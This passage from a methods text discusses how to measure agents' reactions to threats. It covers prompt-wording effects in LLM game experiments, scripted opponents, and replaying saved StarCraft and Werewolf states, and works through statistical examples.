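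The simulator also recorded a cooperative offer whenever a call to a model failed, which happened at least once in 524 games. If 10% of calls had failed in both conditions, the measured increase would be 10% too small. More failures in the baseline would make the prime's effect look larger than it was. Adl and Williams dropped the affected games when they counted peaceful American acquisitions of Greenland, but not when they measured escalation.

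Adl and Williams report that the coercion prime roughly halved the frequency of peaceful acquisitions, from 2.71% to 1.17% of games. This finding has a different weakness, because only 58 games across all four conditions had a peaceful acquisition, and 49 of them were in Danish or Chinese.

### Varying two threats separately

A simulation from December 2025 placed language-model agents in virtual societies and independently varied realistic threats, which endanger a group's material conditions, and symbolic threats, which endanger its values. Realistic threats directly increased hostility. Symbolic threats had a weaker effect and increased hostility only when there was no realistic threat.

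Such a design has four conditions: neither threat, each threat alone, and both together. Suppose average hostility is 2 with neither threat, 6 with only a realistic threat, 3 with only a symbolic one and 6 with both. The symbolic threat then adds 1 point on its own and nothing when a realistic threat is present, so the interaction is

$$(6-6)-(3-2)=-1$$

This comparison has the same form as difference-in-differences, but it does not depend on parallel trends because the researchers assigned both threats. It compares the total effects of the set-ups, since the threats are part of the agents' environment.

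The whole effect of symbolic threats in the simulation is also attributed to favouritism towards an agent's own group. Randomly assigning the threats is not enough to support that claim, because the symbolic threat may have increased both favouritism and hostility without one causing the other. Changing favouritism directly while holding the threat constant would be a stronger test.

### How wording changes the effect

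In experiments with language models, the researcher usually delivers the threat as text, and its wording can affect the estimate. Huynh and colleagues provide a clear example. Their original prompt states that the group "must" reach the target but doesn't specify the player's goal. Another version uses neutral wording and states that only the player's own final payoff matters. The table shows average contributions when copies of one model played together.

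| Model | Original: no risk | Original: 10% or 90% risk | Payoff goal: no risk | Payoff goal: 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the original prompt, the risk of catastrophe had no effect on Claude's contributions. When the prompt stated the goal, a 90% risk raised them by about 20 units. Both comparisons are fair because only the risk changes within each. Neutral wording without the goal barely changed most contributions at zero risk, so the difference between the prompts came from the stated goal. An experimenter who had tried only the original prompt would have concluded that Claude ignores the threat.

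A small addition to the prompt also changed how GPT-4 reacted to an opponent that defected once in the prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues relabelled the options and counted payoffs in points, dollars or coins, and joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two variants, both of which used coins. But GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

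Chupilkin argues that prompts have no well-defined population to sample from, and that even trivial changes in wording may turn the experiment into a different one. This is a good reason not to require identical results from every phrasing, but each condition still needs more than one phrasing, because otherwise researchers cannot separate the effect of the condition from the effect of its wording.

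Suppose four versions of a coercion prime change escalation by 18, 10, 2 and −2 points. The average is 7, with a standard error of about 4.4 if we treat the four versions as a sample of possible wordings. Thousands of games with the first version alone would give a very precise estimate of 18 points, but only for that version. We would learn more about coercion in general by running fewer games with more versions.

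### Threats that no real opponent would make

A scripted opponent does not respond to the agent's moves. The opponent that defected once went on cooperating while GPT-4 defected nine times, earning 90 points instead of the 72 it would have got from mutual cooperation. Most real opponents would have retaliated. The experiment shows how GPT-4 treats an opponent that never retaliates, and GPT-4's later moves might have been different against one that did.

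Forced deviations can be unrealistic too. A pricing algorithm learns from the prices it encounters, and by the end of training its rival may rarely make a sudden deep price cut. The algorithm's response to a forced cut could then depend on a few early experiences rather than a well-practised strategy. Researchers could check this by forcing cuts of several sizes, including some that the algorithm still encounters regularly.

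Huynh and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison between scripts and real partners. Grok contributes almost as much as the script that always gives 4. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 4.5 units per game with five such scripts and 10.5 with five copies of Grok. Both are well below its usual 20, so Luna contributes less when its partners are generous, whether they are scripts or other models. But the drop was larger with scripts, perhaps because Grok's contributions were less regular.

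Even a realistic threat can have a different average effect when a researcher assigns it than in ordinary matches, where opponents choose when to make it. Suppose a bot that sees aircraft adds 6 points of anti-air if its defences are weak and 2 points if they are strong. An experiment that threatens both situations equally often gives an average reaction of 4. If 90% of the aircraft in ordinary matches arrive when defences are weak, the average reaction there is $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 2 = 5.6$. Both averages are correct, but Amos-Binks and Weber try to estimate the second, the average effect on the threatened, from recordings.

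An analyst can use the experiment to estimate the average reaction in recorded matches by measuring the reaction separately for weak and strong defences, then weighting the two results by how often each situation occurs in those matches. This works only if the experiment covers the situations in which real threats arise and records how those situations differ. Adding the extra bot to the StarCraft tournament could meet these conditions fairly well, because the bot would face the same defenders on the same maps. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma has no fog of war, no scouting and no army to build, so its results are of very little use for predicting the size of the reaction in StarCraft.

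## Replays that restart a match from a saved state

An experiment compares averages over different matches, so it cannot show how one particular match would have gone without the threat. A replay can come much closer, because the researcher saves a match just before the threat appears, continues it both with and without the threat, and compares what the agent does. This works if the researcher can copy the simulator's state and each agent's memory while the match is running. As Amos-Binks and Weber point out, an analyst cannot rewind a recorded match.

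### What the saved state has to contain

StarCraft players use "replay" to mean a recording of a match, which is different from restarting the match. *TorchCraft* (2016), a library that connects StarCraft to machine-learning software, stores the frames of past games for researchers to re-examine. These frames show what each player owned, but researchers can't use them to resume a game and play it differently.

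An exact restart needs information that never appears on the screen. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes building a save function for the game Crafter, which required copying a network of linked objects and the internal state of the random-number generator. Without the generator's state, a restored game would produce different random events even if nobody changed anything.

A saved state must include the agents as well as the game. *WhatIf* (2026), a platform for large simulations with language-model agents, stores each agent's position, decisions and full prompt history after every round. A user can fork the simulation from any completed round and change what happens next.

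For StarCraft II, the sequel to the tournament game, the Python library BurnySc2 has commands that save and reload a match in memory. Loading resets the game clock to zero but doesn't reset the bot's step counter. A bot that times its build order by the clock might therefore restart the build order in the middle of a match. This would happen in both branches, so the comparison would measure the behavior of a bot that is wrongly repeating its build order.

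Restarting a match from a saved state is harder in the original StarCraft. OpenBW, a volunteer project, has written a new engine compatible with the game. Developers who control an engine's code can in principle make it copy the whole state of a match, but a researcher would still have to check that this works with tournament bots attached. Each bot would also need a way to save its plans, its counters and the files it has written.

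A simple check is to restore a match and let it run unchanged. If the game and the bots use no randomness, or the saved state includes all of it, the continuation should be identical to the recording. Otherwise, many such continuations should be the same on average as many uninterrupted ones.

### How to branch a match

Let $b$ again be the last window before the agent sees the threat, and $a$ a later window. The procedure is:

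1. Save the match in window $b$.
2. Make a second copy and remove the threat from it.
3. Run each copy $n$ times, up to window $a$.
4. Subtract the average mitigation without the threat from the average with it.
5. Repeat for other threatened matches and average the differences.

For one saved match, the estimate is

$$\hat D_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} Y_{a,k}(1) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} Y_{a,k}(0)$$

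where $k$ numbers the runs. Both branches have the same past, so the estimate does not rely on parallel trends. Averaging over saved states from threatened matches gives the average effect on the threatened.

The researcher has to decide what "without the threat" means. Deleting the aircraft lowers the total value of the opponent's army. Replacing them with ground troops of the same value avoids that, but the defender may respond to the troops by training marines, which count as anti-air. The researcher must also stop the opponent from building new aircraft in this branch, or the threat will return a few windows later.

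The timing of the save also matters, as the choice of $b$ does in difference-in-differences. If the researcher saves just before the sighting and removes only the aircraft, the replay measures the response to the sighting. To include anticipation, the researcher has to save before the agent scouts the aircraft factory and remove the factory too.

### Why one pair of branches is not enough

Suppose a bot makes some of its decisions at random. A researcher saves one match in window 11 and runs each branch five times, with these anti-air totals in window 14:

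| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With aircraft (nothing changed) | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Without aircraft | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The replays with aircraft are unmodified, yet their results range from 5 to 11 points. The second pair alone would suggest that the aircraft reduced the bot's air defences by 1 point, while the fifth alone would suggest an increase of 8. The averages differ by 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. Running each branch 20 times would roughly halve that error.

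The recorded match is only one draw from the possible outcomes with the threat. If the researcher chose it because the bot built unusually many guns, using it as the branch with the threat and replaying only the other branch will exaggerate the reaction.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, measured how much unmodified replays of the game Werewolf differ. In their version, seven players talk and vote to execute a suspect each day, and act secretly at night. Two are werewolves, and the others try to find them. All seven were copies of a DeepSeek model, which can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0.

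Li and colleagues played 30 baseline games and saved a checkpoint at the start of each day. They then replayed the day with one player's speech rewritten, and did this for each living player. In one experiment, they made the vocabulary and sentences simpler or more complex, or kept them about as complex as before. In the other, they varied politeness. They used automatic checks to try to preserve the message's meaning. This gave 289 combinations of player and day, and 4,335 replays. For each combination, each experiment included two control replays without rewriting.

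The control and rewritten replays reused every stored model response up to the player's first rewritten speech, so they were identical until that point and only later responses could add noise.

In the control replays, which kept the wording unchanged, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes still differed from the baseline game. Rewriting in simple language changed 4.2 percentage points more votes than neutral rewriting did, and complex language changed 3.9 points more. Neither difference remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for 15 comparisons. Politeness had no clear effect on votes, and none of the rewrites meaningfully changed how much other players trusted the speaker. Without the controls, a researcher might have attributed all the changed votes to the wording.

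The share of changed votes is a poor measure of a reaction, however. Suppose a player votes for suspect P1 in 90% of runs and for P2 in the rest. Two unmodified runs then disagree 18% of the time. If new wording makes the player always vote for P1, its votes differ from the baseline 10% of the time. Subtracting the 18% gives an effect of −8 points, even though the player's behaviour has changed. If the player was equally likely to vote for either suspect, the measure can't detect any shift between them. Comparing the average number of votes against P1 in each branch avoids this problem. In an exploratory analysis of this kind, Li and colleagues found that speakers with simple language received 0.09 more votes per day than those with neutral rewriting, on a baseline of one vote (p = 0.064).

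An accusation is a threat because it can get a player executed, whereas a change in how someone speaks is not. Researchers could use the same checkpoints to remove an accusation and see whether the accused player defends itself less.

### One decision or the rest of the match

A replay can stop after the agent's next decision or continue with both players free to respond. If it stops there, the history is the same in every branch and the difference between branches is the agent's immediate response. If it continues, the difference also includes the opponent's replies and everything that follows from them.

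Suppose a defender adds two turrets as soon as it sees aircraft. The opponent notices the turrets and retreats, so the defender builds no more. After four windows, the full effect is still two turrets. If the opponent had stayed, the defender might have built two per window, or eight in total. An analyst could force the opponent to repeat its recorded moves, but the opponent would then behave like a scripted one, and some of those moves might no longer be possible.

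The two kinds of replay can give very different answers, as Lorè, Zhu and Heydari found in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). They had four small open-weight models play ten-round games in which both players chose A or B each round. In half of the matches, each player first sent the other a short, non-binding message. They measured how often players switched choices from one round to the next. Across all 19,200 matches, messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9%.

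Lorè and colleagues then took matches with messages, kept the history up to each decision fixed, and changed only the current message. They calculated the probability of each choice before and after the change, so the comparison did not depend on which option a model happened to pick. The table shows by how many percentage points a message lowered the switching rate.

| Model | Whole match played with messages | Current message only, history fixed |
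|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 12.9 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 | 4.4 |

Messages reduced Granite's switching over a whole match from 91.7% to about 18%, but removing the latest message made almost no difference. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the effect came from earlier messages, from the model staying consistent with its earlier statements, or from the way play built up over several rounds.

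The gap between the columns reflects more than the partner's replies. The fixed histories came from matches with messages, where play was already steadier, so another message had less switching to prevent. Inserting a message into the unsteady histories from matches without messages would test its immediate effect more fairly. A study of threats would make the same mistake if it measured the first reaction to aircraft in matches where the agent had already faced them for several windows.

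Lorè and colleagues also replaced the partner's message with unrelated text. For Qwen, this reduced switching by 7.4 points, more than half the reduction from the real message. Some of the effect therefore came from adding any text to the prompt. A control replay that changes nothing can't detect this, so a study of written threats also needs replays with a harmless message of similar length.

The partner's last move can reverse the model's response. Compared with a cooperative message, a self-interested one shifted Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points in one direction if the partner had just chosen A and by 24.3 points in the other if it had just chosen B. Averaging the two shifts gives about 6 points, which hides most of the model's sensitivity.

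### Sampling the same threat many times

The simplest saved state is a written scenario that a model reads and answers once. There is no earlier match to restore, so every new sample starts from the same point. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues used this approach in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes an agent care about something harmless, such as whether a blackmailer burns its own money. The blackmailer can then threaten to burn the money instead of threatening to harm the agent's owner.

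Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat and a pointless one, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled each model 20 times per scenario and counted how often it gave in. A successful method would make a model give in to surrogate threats as often as it originally gave in to ordinary ones. Fine-tuning worked best, and translating the surrogate threat into an ordinary one before the model answered worked almost as well. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much worse. The tests used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

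Their measure is the squared gap between the two rates of giving in, averaged over scenarios. Squaring prevents a gap of +20 points in one scenario from cancelling a gap of −20 in another, but it also turns sampling noise into an apparent difference. If a model has true rates $p$ and $q$, and $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ are the rates in $n$ samples of each, then

$$E[(\hat p - \hat q)^2] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

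When $p = q = 0.5$ and each rate is estimated from 20 samples, the squared gap between the estimates averages 0.025, as large as the squared gap between rates that truly differ by about 16 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues correct for this noise, which makes their estimate unbiased but sometimes negative. Comparing the size of reactions across many saved matches requires the same kind of correction.

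Pointless threats show why a replay needs more than one baseline. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues added instructions to prevent this. If a model gives in to either kind 60% of the time and never hands over money without a threat, comparing ordinary threats with no threat would give an effect of 60 percentage points. Comparing them with pointless threats would give zero, because the model responds to being threatened but not to the harm.

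### What would have happened in one particular run

Running each branch many times averages over the agent's randomness. It does not show whether an agent that built turrets in a particular run would also have built them without the aircraft. To find out, the researcher would have to keep the random part of the decision fixed and change only the threat.

Some methods try to infer the randomness in a language model's choices afterwards. The model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and we can describe its choice as adding random noise to every score and picking the highest total. From the chosen token, an analyst can work out which noise values were possible and reuse them with a changed prompt.

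Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that reusing the noise from the original run preserves the wording of an agent's choice rather than its meaning. In their example, an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the changed scene, it meets a lion, and option 2 is now to confront it. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to choose option 2 again, although a cautious agent should choose something else.

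Their method first classifies the observed action by its meaning, for example as cautious or bold. It then infers the noise behind that meaning, predicts the meaning in the changed scene, and chooses an action that fits. In a test with 250 biographies, they changed a model's internal settings to make the text about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-based one. Their method's drawback is that it needs many samples from the model.

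The lower rate shows that the method keeps professions consistent, as Pona and colleagues intended, but not that the inferred texts are what the model would have written. Suppose an agent builds turrets in 80% of runs with aircraft and 30% of runs without. Of the runs in which it built turrets after seeing aircraft, the share that would have included turrets without the aircraft could be from 12.5% to 37.5%, depending on how the random parts of the two decisions are related. The token-based method would give 37.5% if the choice were a single token. Every value in that range fits the same two averages, so more replays would not show which is correct. A simulator with a saved random-number generator can give a definite answer, but that answer can depend on details such as the order in which the program uses its random numbers.

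The average reaction does not have this problem. It is 50 percentage points in every case, and ordinary replays are enough to estimate it.

### Small differences, changing models and cost

Two branches can diverge for reasons that have little to do with the threat's direct effect. A defender that spends a few seconds building a turret might lose a worker, miss an attack and end up with a different army. The difference in averages still validly estimates the full effect, but it becomes noisier. If the standard deviation within each branch grows from 2 points to 10, the researcher needs 25 times as many runs for the same precision.

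Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, studied how interaction can magnify a small change. Language models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same strategic personality described either in plain prose or as a bulleted list. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose and 23.0% with the list, a difference of 75.2 percentage points. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the average difference was 27.1 points. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek V3.2.

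An earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), puts the largest difference at 76 points and reports that the same change shifted another model's result by only 1 point. Both studies changed the set-up of both players before the match began, so they don't measure how fast two branches diverge after a threat to one player. But they show that a replay should preserve the exact format of each agent's prompt and memory. If the researcher restores a history as a summary instead of the original text, the agent may behave differently even if the summary leaves nothing out.

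A researcher may also be unable to restore the same model if the company has replaced or updated it since the original match. Running both branches at the same time keeps the comparison between them fair, but the result describes the new model rather than the original. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy.

Replays can be inexpensive. Li and colleagues spent about $195 on their 4,335 replays, or 4.5 cents each, although each one covered only a single game day. Long StarCraft matches with large models would cost more.

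One pair of branches is too few to study a single match, but one pair per match can be enough to estimate an average over many matches. Suppose reactions vary between matches with a standard deviation of 3 points, and runs of the same branch vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows two ways to divide 2,000 runs, assuming the matches are independent.

| Saved matches | Runs per branch | Standard error of the average reaction |
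|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.13 |

### Testing difference-in-differences against replays

Replays could test whether difference-in-differences works for game-playing agents. A researcher would run a tournament in a simulator that saves every match, estimate the reaction from the recordings alone, and then estimate it again by replaying the same threatened matches from the window before the sighting. The two estimates should agree if the assumptions behind the first are correct.

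The replays would also show what went wrong if they did not agree. In this example, the agents do not anticipate the threat:

| Average anti-air | Window $b$ | Window $a$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened matches | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Unthreatened matches | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Threatened matches, replayed without aircraft | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 6 − 2 = 4 points, while the replays give 10 − 9 = 1 point. Without the aircraft, threatened agents would have gained 5 points, 3 more than the agents in unthreatened matches. The parallel trends assumption is therefore off by 3 points, which is the full difference between the two estimates. This error is normally impossible to observe because recordings don't contain the last row of the table.

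The comparison is fair only if both methods measure the same effect over the same matches and windows, on the same scale and with the same match weights. If opponents in unthreatened matches spent their money on ground troops, the replays should replace the aircraft with ground troops instead of just deleting the aircraft. A three-way regression averages over many windows with its own weights, so the researcher would have to use those weights to average the replay effects.

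The same saved matches could test several estimators. A researcher could run the three-way regression with and without the window-by-match constants and see which version comes closer to the replay results. That would show whether using the attacker as a comparison helps or hurts. The researcher could also compare the regression's single coefficient with estimates from the methods for staggered timing.

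Werewolf may be easier to start with than StarCraft, since Li and colleagues have already shown that checkpoints work there. The threat would be the first accusation against a player, and the mitigation would be the number of statements that player makes in its own defence. Accusations arrive at different times, and players who have behaved suspiciously are more likely to face them. Both problems also make tournament recordings difficult to interpret, so the game would be a demanding test. The researcher would need to save the game immediately before each accusation, because replaying from the start of the day could also change the conversation that came before it.
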